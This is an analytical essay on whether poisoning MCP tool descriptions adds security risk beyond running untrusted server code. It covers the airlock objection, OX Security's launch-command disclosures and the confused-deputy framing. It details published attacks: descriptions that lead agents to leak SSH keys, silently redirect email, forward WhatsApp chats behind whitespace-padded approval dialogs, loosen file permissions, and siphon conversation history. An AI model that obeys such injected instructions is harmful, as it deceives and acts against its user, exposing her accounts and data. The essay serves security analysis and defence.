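# Does tool poisoning add risk beyond installing untrusted code?

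## Tool servers, tool descriptions and the question of added risk

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as reading files, searching databases or sending messages. It does this by calling tools, which are functions that other programs supply. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let any AI application connect to any tool without special code for each pairing. The announcement of the standard's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites one directory of more than 18,000 tool servers, the programs that supply the tools. *When MCP Servers Attack*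 (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that community developers wrote the vast majority of tool servers and that the sites listing them do not yet have robust audits.

A user who connects an agent to one of these servers therefore accepts both code and text from a stranger. The code runs when the agent calls a tool. The text consists of the tools' names and descriptions, which the model reads to decide what to call. An attacker can hide instructions in that text. Since the same attacker also writes the code, people who work on agent security disagree about whether the text adds any risk.

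### Hosts, clients and servers

The standard's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, and it holds the model and the conversation. The server is the program that offers the tools. The host runs a separate client to connect to each server.

In MCP, "server" describes a role, and the program may run on the user's own laptop. A local server is a process that the host starts on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the two communicate over the process's standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has, with one message to a line. A remote server runs on its provider's machine, usually serves many users at once, and receives its messages over HTTP, as a website does. The two look much alike in a settings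 file, where a local server needs a launch command and a remote one needs a web address. But a local server's start-up code runs directly on the user's machine, as Zhao and colleagues note, while a remote server's start-up code runs on the provider's infrastructure.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a user has connected two servers to her host, a calculator from a developer she has never heard of and an email service she trusts. When she opens the host, it launches each local server and contacts each remote one. Older versions of the protocol required a handshake at this point. The July 2026 version dropped it, so the host can send its first real request immediately.

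That request is for the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a prose description and a schema of the parameters the tool accepts, with an optional display title and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. Together these items make up the tool metadata. The server's author writes all of it, and the protocol does not ensure that it matches what the code does. The model cannot check this either, because it receives the description but not the implementation.

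Next the host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the host's standing instructions and the user's messages. The dispute depends on this step. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The connections follow this principle, since the calculator's client never carries the email server's traffic. But the model reads both servers' descriptions together in its context and takes both as guidance. One server can therefore affect another through the model, without a direct connection between them, as the security firm Trail of Bits argued in *Jumping the line* (2025). Few hosts inspect the descriptions before adding them to the context. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found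 that five had no static validation, meaning no automatic check of the metadata before the model reads it.

Some hosts now load full tool definitions only when they are needed. Definitions for hundreds of tools can fill some 150,000 tokens (word fragments), against roughly 2,000 if the host loads only what a task requires, according to Model Context Protocol's *client best practices*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a session with only tool names by default, and the model searches for the rest. Each search loads up to five tools by default, according to Anthropic's *tool search*. This reduces the amount of tool text that enters the context but doesn't keep it all out. Anthropic also lets a server mark its own tools to load at the start of every session, and its 2 KB limit on descriptions still leaves room for several paragraphs of instructions.

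When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the host may ask her permission before making the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call and that the host "should" show the inputs first. In standards of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. By the time the host asks for approval, every tool description it has loaded could already have influenced the model.

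The server's code runs only then, with the arguments the model supplied. The host adds the result to the context, and the model continues. If the server changes its tools during the conversation, it can notify the host, which fetches the new list and updates the tool descriptions in the model's context.

### What tool poisoning is

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in tool metadata so that the agent acts for the attacker. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions from material it reads while working, not from its user.

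The notice's first example is a tool that adds two numbers. Its description begins with this purpose, followed by instructions for the model to read a private key from the user's disk, pass the contents along in a spare text parameter, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The function itself returns a correct sum and doesn't open any files. The agent reads the key with its own permissions and sends it to the server as an ordinary argument.

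Zhao and colleagues define poisoning more broadly. Their category of tool metadata poisoning also includes descriptions that exaggerate a tool's usefulness so that the model will prefer it, and parameters that request more data than the job needs, such as a restaurant-booking tool that asks for the diner's medical details. An exaggerated description is closer to false advertising, and it counts as poisoning only if it gets the agent to do something for the attacker that the user would not want. Excessive parameters are harder to classify because the model hands over the data even though they contain no explicit instruction.

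The objection is that a malicious server doesn't need tool poisoning, because its author also wrote its code. As the blog den.dev points out, an unknown program on the user's own computer can steal data directly, without prompt injection. On this view, tool poisoning is an elaborate way of doing what malware already does, and the remedy is still to avoid installing untrusted software.

The argument that tool poisoning adds risk is that poisoned text acts on the agent rather than the machine, so it can reach whatever the agent can, including other servers' tools and accounts that the malicious code could never reach. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the Invariant Labs notice, answered critics similarly in the discussion thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, attributing the problem to indirect prompt injection rather than poor isolation between servers.

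The adding tool supports both positions, depending on where it runs. If it runs on the user's laptop with her full permissions, its code could open the key file itself, so the poisoned description is unnecessary. If it runs on a remote server, its code cannot reach her disk, so the attacker can get the file only through the description.

### A test for added risk

We can settle such cases by writing two lists for one server in one place. The place is where the server runs and what constrains it there, such as a laptop with no restrictions, a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach) or a provider's cloud. The first list, the code path, contains everything the server's code can do from there. The second, the metadata path, contains everything the server's metadata can make the agent do.

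What a tool server's code can do depends on the permissions of its process and the arguments the model sends it, while what its metadata can lead the agent to do depends on the agent's authority. That authority covers everything the agent can read or do through all its tools, files and connected accounts. A server with very few permissions may be connected to an agent with many, so its metadata may be able to do more than its code.

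An attacker needs tool poisoning to achieve a goal that appears only on the second list. If a goal appears on both lists, poisoning adds risk only if it is harder to detect or more reliable than untrusted code.

Malicious code can be detected in the source, if the source is available, or when a process opens files it has no reason to open. A poisoned description is plain prose that anyone could read in the raw tool list, but users seldom see that list, and the agent's resulting actions look like normal work. If poisoned descriptions are harder to notice than malicious code, they add risk even though an attack doesn't depend on them.

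Malicious code, once it runs, is more reliable than a poisoned tool description, because code does the same thing every time and a model may ignore an instruction. Zhao and colleagues ran each of their attacks fifteen times on each of ten pairings of host and model, using the leading models of mid-2025. Malicious start-up code and malicious tool functions succeeded in every trial, while poisoned tool metadata succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average. The metadata attack never worked on GPT-4o inside the code editor Cursor, but always worked on GPT-4o inside fast-agent, a host with a one-line system prompt. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. The odds that poisoned metadata will work therefore vary with the host and the model.

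The test keeps the server's location fixed because the user or her employer usually decides what may run on her laptop, although an attacker would no doubt prefer to have code there. It also leaves tool results off both lists because the model reads them only after it has called the tool, whereas it reads descriptions without a call. A server can still put instructions in those results, so clean metadata does not make a server's text safe, and a full audit would have to check the results as well.

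### A calculator beside an email tool

The author of the unknown calculator might want to read the mail that the user sends through the trusted email service. The calculator's code adds two numbers and does nothing else. Its description claims that, for technical reasons, the email tool must send every message to a certain address, with the real recipient's name moved into the body, and that the agent need not tell the user. Invariant Labs ran this experiment on Cursor, and the agent sent the mail to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the email call. This kind of attack, in which one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool, is called shadowing. It works without the agent ever calling the calculator.

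If the calculator runs on a remote server, its code receives the numbers the model sends and can return wrong sums, but it has no mail credentials and no connection to the email server. An attacker who controls the calculator can therefore reach the user's mail only through the model, by poisoning the tool's description.

If the same calculator is installed on her laptop without a sandbox, its code runs under her account and can look for the email service's credentials. It may well find them, since the host's configuration file typically stores credentials for other servers. The code can then send mail, or perhaps read the whole mailbox, without the model's help. Poisoning could achieve the same goal, but the code is more reliable. If the code can't get at the credentials, only poisoning can achieve the goal, even on her own machine.

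Other goals sort differently, on the assumption that the agent has these two servers' tools and no others:

| Attacker's goal | Remote calculator | Local calculator, no sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect outgoing email | Metadata only: poisoning is decisive | Both, if the code can find the mail credentials |
| Learn what the user has told the agent | Metadata only, through an extra parameter: poisoning is decisive | Both, if the host saves conversations where the code can read them |
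| Steal a private key from the disk | Neither | Code only |
| Give the user false sums | Both, and the code is surer | Both, and the code is surer |

The third row changes from "neither" to "metadata only" once the user connects a tool that reads files. The remote calculator's code has not changed, but its description can now direct the agent to the key. The calculator is more dangerous because she installed another tool, which she may have every reason to trust.

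## What the server's own code can already do

If the user installs the unknown calculator on her laptop without a sandbox, its code can achieve all four of the attacker's goals, though two of them require that the code can read the mail credentials or the saved conversations. The objection to tool poisoning is strong to the extent that these conditions hold.

### A program with the user's permissions

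When the host launches a local server, the new process runs with the permissions of the user who opened the host, and MCP does not restrict them. The process can read and change the same files as the user, start other programs and connect to the internet. It may also inherit the host's environment variables, which are named settings where developers often keep passwords for databases and cloud services.

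Start-up code runs before the server answers the host's request for its tools, so a malicious server can copy the user's keys and send them off before the model reads the server's tool descriptions. If the user fetches the server through a package manager, an install script in the package may run even earlier.

Besides stealing files, the server's code can add itself to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so that it survives the removal of the server. It can edit the host's configuration file to change the command that launches a server the user trusts. It can also rewrite the tool descriptions in that trusted server's files, or the standing instructions that many coding agents load at the start of a session. Some agents, including Claude Code, can run from the command line without a window, so the code could start the user's agent itself and give it a prompt.

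These last steps make the objection stronger than its critics usually allow. Unrestricted code on the user's account can do anything to her files that a poisoned description could. It can also choose much of what the model reads, which gives it a way to use the agent's authority too. On this argument, an attacker who can run such code can already do almost everything that poisoned metadata would allow, so poisoning the metadata adds little.

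Published versions of the objection are more modest. Den Delimarsky, who writes the blog den.dev, sets aside MCP's vocabulary in his 2025 essay *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*. He describes a local server as a program that someone downloads and runs under her own account, and a remote server as a web service that may ask her to sign in. People have had decades to learn caution about both. Delimarsky adds that a program can take a good deal of data from a PC without administrator rights. He considers warning dialogs a necessary safeguard, but a limited one because users routinely click through them.

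His comparison fitted how people used MCP at the time. In April 2025 the software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that most servers were programs people installed on their own computers.

### The wrong side of the airlock

The best-known statement of the principle behind the objection is a comment by anaisbetts in the Hacker News thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*. Anaisbetts wrote that the published attacks were mostly examples of "being on the wrong side of the airlock", and linked to a 2006 post on a Microsoft developer blog. The comment's example was a local server that tricks an AI into reading the user's keys when the server could read them itself.

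The airlock stands for a privilege boundary, the line between what an attacker can already do and what a successful attack would let them do. Suppose someone reports a bug that lets a computer's administrator delete system files. Administrators can already delete those files, so the bug gives them no new power. It may deserve a fix, but security teams commonly decline to call it a vulnerability. The same reasoning applies to the local server and the keys.

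The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's *Security Policy* explains that when a host launches a local server, both programs might run with equivalent privileges, and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", meaning it can run any program the attacker likes. A malicious client likewise has full control over the server process it started. The project's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries used to build clients and servers, therefore do not defend either program against the other. If a report shows only that one can crash or stall the other over this local channel, the project wants it filed as an ordinary bug.

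Under the policy, the same flaw does count as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it through a remote connection or if it lets a program escape a sandbox. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that isolation themselves, because the local channel "is not a sandbox". The argument for the exemption therefore holds only if the server already has the user's permissions.

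The maintainers use the policy to decide which flaws in the specification and the SDKs they will treat as security problems. The objection also applies the policy's principle to how much danger a user faces, although that principle takes no account of how easily she could notice an attack.

The replies in the thread mostly contested the premise. One commenter, jstanley, argued that a user who gives an agent access to her SSH key, the private file that logs her in to other machines, may not realise that she has also given the company behind a weather tool a way to ask for it. Another, wanderingbort, read Invariant Labs' scenario as involving a remote server. Beurer-Kellner wrote that the package manager should vet local servers and that remote ones are harder to verify. Together, these comments show little disagreement about an unrestricted local server.

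### Packages and extensions

In the comment, anaisbetts also claimed that the other complaints about MCP apply to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and to extensions for the code editor VS Code. This is right for local code. An npm package runs with the permissions of whoever runs it, and a VS Code extension runs with the permissions of the editor. Developers install many of both, usually without reading the code. In *Smarter Models, Dumber Security*, manveerc writes that MCP is roughly where npm was around 2015, with no package signing, no sandboxing and no isolation between servers at runtime.

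Browser extensions are a poorer match. An extension must declare which sites and functions it needs, and an ordinary one cannot browse the user's disk. But one with permission to read every site can read the mail in an open tab, because the user is already logged in. A local tool server can easily read the disk but needs more work to reach the user's live sessions.

In the thread, jstanley offered a different analogy for shadowing, comparing it to not realising that each VS Code plugin has access to all the others. He meant this as a point against the objection, but for local code it supports the objection, because a malicious VS Code extension can already tamper with other extensions by changing their files.

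Even so, the code path is not a small risk. Familiar attacks on packages do great damage, and tool servers give attackers another way to deliver them. The security company Wiz's *Research Briefing* shows an "official" server for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, that has no connection with Azure. The security company OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to eleven directories of tool servers, and nine published it without a security review, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in the newsletter bdtechtalks. GitHub rejected the entry, and the coding agent Cline's directory did not respond. The objection assumes that attackers can get strangers to run a malicious server, and the test suggests that they can at least get one listed easily. Attackers have already published malicious server packages.

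### OX Security and the launch command

The directory test was part of a larger campaign. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP, and the argument that followed centered on the airlock principle.

To launch a local server, an application gives the SDK a command and its arguments, and the SDK passes them to the operating system. If the command doesn't start a working server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run. OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that let people configure their own local server through its interface. Any command they entered ran on the machine that hosted the tool. OX traced the behaviour through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, to Anthropic's original MCP code.

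OX then looked for applications that let an outsider supply the command. It ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, made more than thirty disclosures and obtained more than ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. LangFlow, an open-source workflow builder that IBM owns, accepted server configurations from people who had not logged in, and OX found 915 copies of it reachable from the internet. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted a local launch command if someone altered the request in transit.

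Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic telling OX that it rejected the finding because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The reference to a file change fits cases in which an agent edits a configuration file on the user's computer, but not LangFlow, where the owner of the machine approved nothing. Anthropic is also often credited with a longer defence, that the design is a secure default and that developers must clean their own inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this is OX's paraphrase and that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected".

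Others gave much the same answer, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects their replies. LangChain said the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input, the makers of the server framework FastMCP pointed out that a local connection starts a process by design, and Cursor noted that the user must accept any edit to the configuration file.

The technical argument for leaving the SDK unchanged is that a function meant to start programs cannot easily tell good programs from bad ones. Strict filtering would break the local connection, and loose filtering would let a permitted command run the harmful one. OX Security's test of Flowise, another agent builder, shows the second problem. Flowise permitted only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but OX bypassed both measures in one step because one of the permitted commands can run other commands. OX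 argues that this instead supports changing the SDK, because piecemeal filters fail while the SDK underneath will launch anything.

OX mostly proposed measures other than filtering, however. It suggested that developers fix a list of commands in advance and let users choose from it, or that the SDK require an explicit setting, with a name that signals danger, before it runs an arbitrary command. A fixed list would have closed the hole in LangFlow. It would suit a desktop host less well, because people use such hosts to add servers the developer has never heard of. The warning setting would take little work to add and might have caught some careless uses, but it would not have stopped a developer who copied it from an example.

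Most of the disagreement depends on who supplies the command and whose machine runs it. When a user types a launch command into her own settings on her own laptop, she gains no power she lacked, and Anthropic is right to see no vulnerability. When a web application runs a command that a stranger typed, the stranger crosses a security boundary, and someone has made a serious mistake. OX and Anthropic differ over whether the SDK should have made that mistake harder. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) takes a position between them. It treats implementations that let hostile input reach an execution environment as a high-severity problem, and expects implementers to make their systems secure by default. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic revised its security guidance after OX's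 report to advise caution with such connections. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision of the standard moved still more enforcement to endpoints and developers.

The 150 million downloads OX cites measure how widely people use the software, but an application with a fixed launch command, which is the intended use, exposes nothing through this route. OX's estimate of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit, and it counted about 7,000 servers that anyone could reach from the internet.

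For tool poisoning, the most relevant case is Windsurf, an AI code editor that let the model edit the file listing which local servers to launch. OX set up a website with a hidden instruction that led the model to add an entry to the file, and Windsurf ran the new command without asking for the user's approval. Anthropic's point about permission therefore fails for this product, although OX found that every other editor it tested required some action from the user. A poisoned tool description reaches the same model, so in a host with this flaw, a remote server's author could use text to get code running on the user's laptop. The objection assumes that the attacker can already run code there.

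### Which credentials the code can read

The objection is strongest when the agent's power comes from secrets in ordinary files, and MCP has put many secrets in such files. A server that works with GitHub or Slack needs a credential for the account, and the usual instructions tell users to paste it into the host's configuration file. The blog post *I broke MCP security in 4 lines of JSON* describes setting up ten popular servers exactly as their official instructions directed. A security scan scored the setup 2 out of 100. The access tokens were stored in plain text, in a file with a predictable location that any program on the machine could read.

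Static API keys, which are long passwords for programs, make credential theft worse because they often work from any computer until someone cancels them. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* reports that 53% of servers rely on these keys, while 8.5% use OAuth, the sign-in system in which an account provider issues tokens with limited permissions. If the calculator server's code copies another server's key from the configuration file, the attacker can use that account from elsewhere for months, even after the user deletes the calculator. A poisoned description gives the attacker access to the account only while the agent is running and the model complies.

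Other credentials take more effort. The table assumes a malicious local server with no sandbox and no administrator rights.

| What the attacker wants | Can the code simply read it? | What else the code could try |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the host's configuration file | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| SSH key without a passphrase | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| SSH key with a passphrase | Only in encrypted form | Ask the helper program that holds the unlocked key to log in |
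| Password in the operating system's keychain | Depends on the system | Trigger a permission prompt and hope she accepts |
| Session in her web browser | Usually encrypted on disk | Use the techniques of password-stealing malware, or wait for a new login |
| Account token in a vendor's cloud | No | Steal the host's own login to the vendor, or start the agent |
| Action that needs a touch on a hardware key | No | Wait until she touches it for another purpose |

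Protection for saved passwords varies by operating system. On Windows, a program running under the user's account can generally read the passwords that other programs have saved in the system's credential store. On a Mac, the system normally asks the user before it releases a password to a program that did not store it. This gives her a chance to refuse, though the request may look plausible if it appears just after she has installed a new tool. macOS also asks before a program opens certain folders, such as Documents, but it often treats a process as part of the application that launched it. A server can then use access she meant to give only to her host.

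The code path cannot reach tokens kept in a vendor's cloud, and this is its clearest limit. Some hosts let the user connect her mail or calendar through the vendor's website, and the vendor then keeps the account token on its own machines. The host on her laptop sends requests without holding the token. Willison (2026) quoted a comment by Sean Lynch that MCP's real value is that it can keep the login process out of the agent's context, and perhaps entirely out of the harness, the program that runs the model. A malicious calculator can search the whole disk without finding her mail password, because it isn't stored there.

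The code can still get around this. The host needs its own login to prove to the vendor who the user is, and code that steals this login may be able to send requests as her. If the vendor ties the login to one device, the code can work from that device. It can also start the agent or alter what the agent reads, then let the agent use the connected mail account in the normal way. An action that needs her physical touch is the hardest target, but the code can change what she sees on the screen when she approves it.

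So for an unrestricted local server, poisoning can achieve little that the server's own code can't. But it can offer an easier and less noticeable way into the accounts in the lower half of the table. To take over a browser session or a host's login, malware has to search through protected files, wait for the user or raise a prompt, and security software looks for this behaviour. The agent already has the mail account open, so a poisoned description only has to get it to make one more call to the email tool.

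## What a poisoned description can make the agent do

The calculator's author cannot call the email tool directly, but the agent can. The reply to the airlock objection is that the author can use the agent's connection to the email tool, and its permission to use it, by putting instructions to the model in the calculator's description.

The descriptions of the calculator and email tools are already in the model's context when the user asks the agent to send a message. The model fills in the recipient and text of the email call based on everything in its context, including whatever the calculator's author wrote. The host sends the call over a connection the user has already authorised, so the email server receives a well-formed request from a known client and sends the message.

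Every program works as designed. The standard's architecture page, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes the host responsible for the boundaries between servers, and the host has kept the calculator from using the email connection. But none of these programs checks whether the user or the calculator's author chose the email's recipient.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, after a case from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the case. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, so the engineers let it write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same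 directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. He finds no faulty line of code. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a check for the billing file's name would have protected only one sensitive file.

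The parts of his case correspond closely to those of an agent:

| | Tymshare | An agent with two tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Who misuses it | A customer | The calculator's author |
| What that person supplies | A file name | Sentences in a tool description |
| The authority that person lacks | Permission to write in the system directory | Use of the victim's email account |
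| The check that passes anyway | The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there | The email server confirms that the request comes from the user's client |
| The damage | Overwritten billing records | Mail sent to the attacker |

The cases differ in how the attacker influences the deputy. Tymshare's customer typed a file name into a field meant for file names, and the compiler used it as one. A tool description is prose with no such fields, and nothing in the agent's context marks a sentence as applying only to the calculator.

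This makes the agent harder to fix. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To direct the output to the billing file, the customer would have had to supply a capability for it, which he didn't have. A model can't keep permissions attached to the sentences it reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Current models predict the next token from all the text so far and enforce no boundary between instructions and data. On this view, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a model.

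They can still limit the agent's access. In the Hacker News thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a commenter called hinkley identified the attack as a confused deputy problem and repeated an old lesson about it: "You cannot give away that which you don't yourself have."

### An adding tool that asks for private files

Invariant Labs tested its poisoned adding tool, described earlier, on the code editor Cursor. The agent read the user's SSH key and the host's configuration file, then passed their contents to the tool in the spare text argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and the expanded view still hid the key.

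The function that Invariant Labs published ignores the spare argument and returns the sum. If the server runs on the user's laptop, the key has only moved from one program on the laptop to another, and the attacker still needs a way to send it out of the user's systems. Willison's simplified version of the tool does this by posting the argument to an outside address before returning the sum.

But an unrestricted local server that can run that line could also have opened both files itself, so the attack in the first experiment gives it no new access. The attack may help the server avoid detection by security software, because Cursor opens the key file and the server only sends out text it received.

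A remote server doesn't need the extra line, because the argument reaches the attacker's machine as soon as the agent makes the call, and the server can record it with ordinary web service logging. Some local tools also send data out through ordinary code. For example, a translation tool that forwards text to its maker's service would forward a private key too.

Stolen data can also leave through a server the user trusts. *Security Advisory*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a leak through Anthropic's Slack server, which Anthropic no longer maintains. Slack fetches the links in a message to build previews. Even if an agent can post only to a private channel, it can write stolen data into a link, and Slack will then send the data to whoever runs the linked site. Someone who checks tools only for the ability to message strangers would miss this.

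According to Willison, an agent is generally open to data theft when it combines access to private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The poisoned description supplies the instructions. The attacker has to find the other two among the agent's tools or build them into the malicious server.

### An adding tool that redirects email

In Invariant Labs' second Cursor experiment, the shadowing attack described earlier, the redirected email itself carries its contents to the attacker, so the malicious server needs no harmful code. Invariant published the tool with a placeholder where the function's code would go, and the attack would work equally well with a correct adding function.

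The description gives the model reasons not to use the real address: a supposed fault in how the system relays mail, and a warning that using that address would crash the application and destroy data. Invariant named the lesson "Shadowing Is Enough" because the attack can work even when the user's log shows only calls to tools she trusts.

The attack captures only mail that the user sends through the agent while the malicious server is connected. The intended recipient gets nothing unless the attacker forwards the message, so the user might eventually notice that no reply has come. To steal older mail, the description would also need an instruction to search the mailbox, and the email server would need to support searching.

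An unrestricted local server could often do more with its own code than with a poisoned description, since mail credentials copied from the disk may give access to the whole mailbox. If the vendor keeps the mail token in its cloud, the poisoned description is the simpler method.

### A fact of the day and a WhatsApp account

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applies shadowing to private messages. The agent was connected to whatsapp-mcp, a trusted server that reads and sends messages from the user's account, and to an attacker's server that offered a fact of the day. The attacker's tool description was harmless when the user approved it but changed at the second launch, a technique called a rug pull.

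The new description contained instructions to send every WhatsApp message to a number presented as a relay, and to append the list of recent chats if the agent had already fetched it. Cursor's agent complied and sent the chat history through WhatsApp without calling the fact tool. The attacker's server received none of it. WhatsApp's encryption could not prevent this because the agent reads messages after the account has decrypted them.

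Before sending the message, Cursor showed an approval dialog with an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The tool description had included an instruction to put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushed that text out of view. The dialog also hid its scrollbar.

Many MCP applications run tools without asking the user for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% make the user approve a call before the tool runs. A fifth have neither an approval step nor a list that restricts which tools are active. These figures count projects, including developers' testing tools, so they don't show what share of users go without approval. They do suggest that hosts like Cursor and Claude Desktop, which ask by default, are stricter than most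 MCP applications.

Invariant argued that isolating the attacker's server in a sandbox is "not a relevant mitigation", since the attack relies only on the agent's readiness to follow instructions. That is correct for the attack it ran, but an unrestricted server may not need the poisoned description. In *Show HN*, whatsapp-mcp's developer, lharries, explains that the server stores all messages in a database on the user's machine. Any program running under the user's account could probably open that database and copy the complete history, whereas the poisoned agent could leak only what it had already loaded.

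Local code may also have been able to send the stolen data out through WhatsApp. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp tool server whose bridge, the part that connects to WhatsApp, accepted requests without authentication before version 0.2.1. Any program run by the same user could send messages from her account and attach private files. OSV published the entry in July 2026 and rated the flaw high in severity. If the fact-of-the-day server ran locally beside a bridge like this one, the server's code could have carried out the whole theft.

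Two days after the first demonstration, Invariant added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed her chats, it read the message and leaked her contacts. The text from the first attack did not work unchanged, so the researchers had to disguise the new instructions as the end of a message record. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

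If that is right, an attacker who gets a server installed has an advantage over one who has only the user's phone number. But the attacker with the phone number doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything, so a WhatsApp-connected agent would still be at some risk if the user removed every server she distrusted.

### Instructions that take effect early or wait

Trail of Bits calls the technique "line jumping" because the description takes effect before any approval step. Its example targets the shell, the command line through which coding agents run programs. According to the poisoned description, the user's operating system is an obscure relative of Linux on which every command needs a special prefix. In fact, the prefix gives every account on the machine access to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other hosts that Trail of Bits tested followed the instruction when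 they used other tools, so even a harmless question about remaining disk space could expose the directory.

An unrestricted local server could change those permissions in one line of start-up code. The demonstration matters more for a remote server, whose author can use a paragraph of text to make the agent run a command on a laptop that the server's code cannot access. This works only if the agent has a shell tool, and loosened permissions don't send any data to the attacker. They help only someone who can already reach the machine through another account.

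Trail of Bits also suggests, but did not demonstrate, that a description could make the model write subtly insecure code or leave warnings out of its summary of security alerts. These seem to be the cases where poisoning offers the most to an attacker who can already run code on the developer's machine. Malicious code could edit the developer's source files directly, but she might wonder where the changes came from. If the agent writes the insecure code, it is part of work she requested, so she has to spot the flaw itself.

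A second post, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, gives the example of a tool that poses as a spellchecker required for compliance. Its description instructs the model to call the tool only when the words "thank you" appear, and to pass it the entire conversation each time. An attacker could collect only valuable conversations by choosing a narrower trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account or a string that looks like a cloud service's secret key. The theft can continue for weeks or months if the server stays connected.

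Here the agent does call the poisoned tool, and it passes the conversation as an argument. If the server is remote, the call itself sends the conversation off the user's machine. If the server is local, its code has to send the conversation onward. Where the host saves transcripts in ordinary files, the local server's code can read them without involving the model or waiting for a trigger.

Trail of Bits nonetheless argues that an attacker would rather poison the description than take control of the machine. Opening a shell on someone's computer is easy to notice, and a single discovery can waste a long effort. The attacker who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, spent nearly two years on it. In a company, the host may also run in a container that holds nothing else of value.

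The point about containers is good, because code confined to a container may find no interesting files there, while the conversation passing through it could be full of secrets. The point about noise is weaker, because it compares the description with one of the noisiest things code can do. A local server that copies a transcript file and sends it out makes about as much noise as the poisoned tool, which also has to send the conversation out. The poisoned tool has the added drawback that the model must write the whole conversation into the argument, which takes time in a long session and may be visible to the user.

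### Why separating the servers misses the problem

In the Hacker News thread, Beurer-Kellner replied to people who wanted better isolation between servers, arguing that the problem lies in the context the servers share. The email attack still works if the user puts the calculator and the email server in separate containers with no route between them. It uses the connection that carries the calculator's description to the model and the one that carries the model's call to the email server, and the agent needs both to do its job.

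Another commenter, AlexCoventry, proposed running everything in an isolated environment that contains no secrets worth stealing. This would limit the agent as well as separate the servers. vlovich123 objected that the attack crosses such environments by design, since MCP exists to connect them. The proposal would protect an agent that only writes code in a disposable machine, but not one that handles the user's mail, because that agent needs access to her mail account wherever it runs.

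A third commenter, lsaferite, asked why anyone would use an untrusted tool in the first place. The question is fair for an unrestricted local server, since the user has given the program access to her whole account. It is less fair for a remote calculator, because she may reasonably trust a stranger to add numbers when the worst the code can do is return a wrong sum. She never agreed to trust the stranger with her email, and she gets no warning when she connects the calculator that she is doing so.

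Several people in the thread wanted models to treat outside text only as information, not as instructions. Beurer-Kellner doubted that a useful agent could work this way, because an agent asked to install a library has to read and follow the library's instructions. wat10000 replied that such instructions are really a conditional statement (anyone who wants the library should take these steps), and that the model should judge whether the steps serve the user's request.

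Tool descriptions make this judgement difficult because their purpose is to tell the model when and how to act. A rule that a description may govern only its own tool would clearly exclude the email and WhatsApp attacks and the shell command. It would not exclude the conversation theft, because that description tells the model only when to call the spellchecker and what to send it. The adding tool that requires a private key also follows the rule, except that its description tells the agent to open files first.

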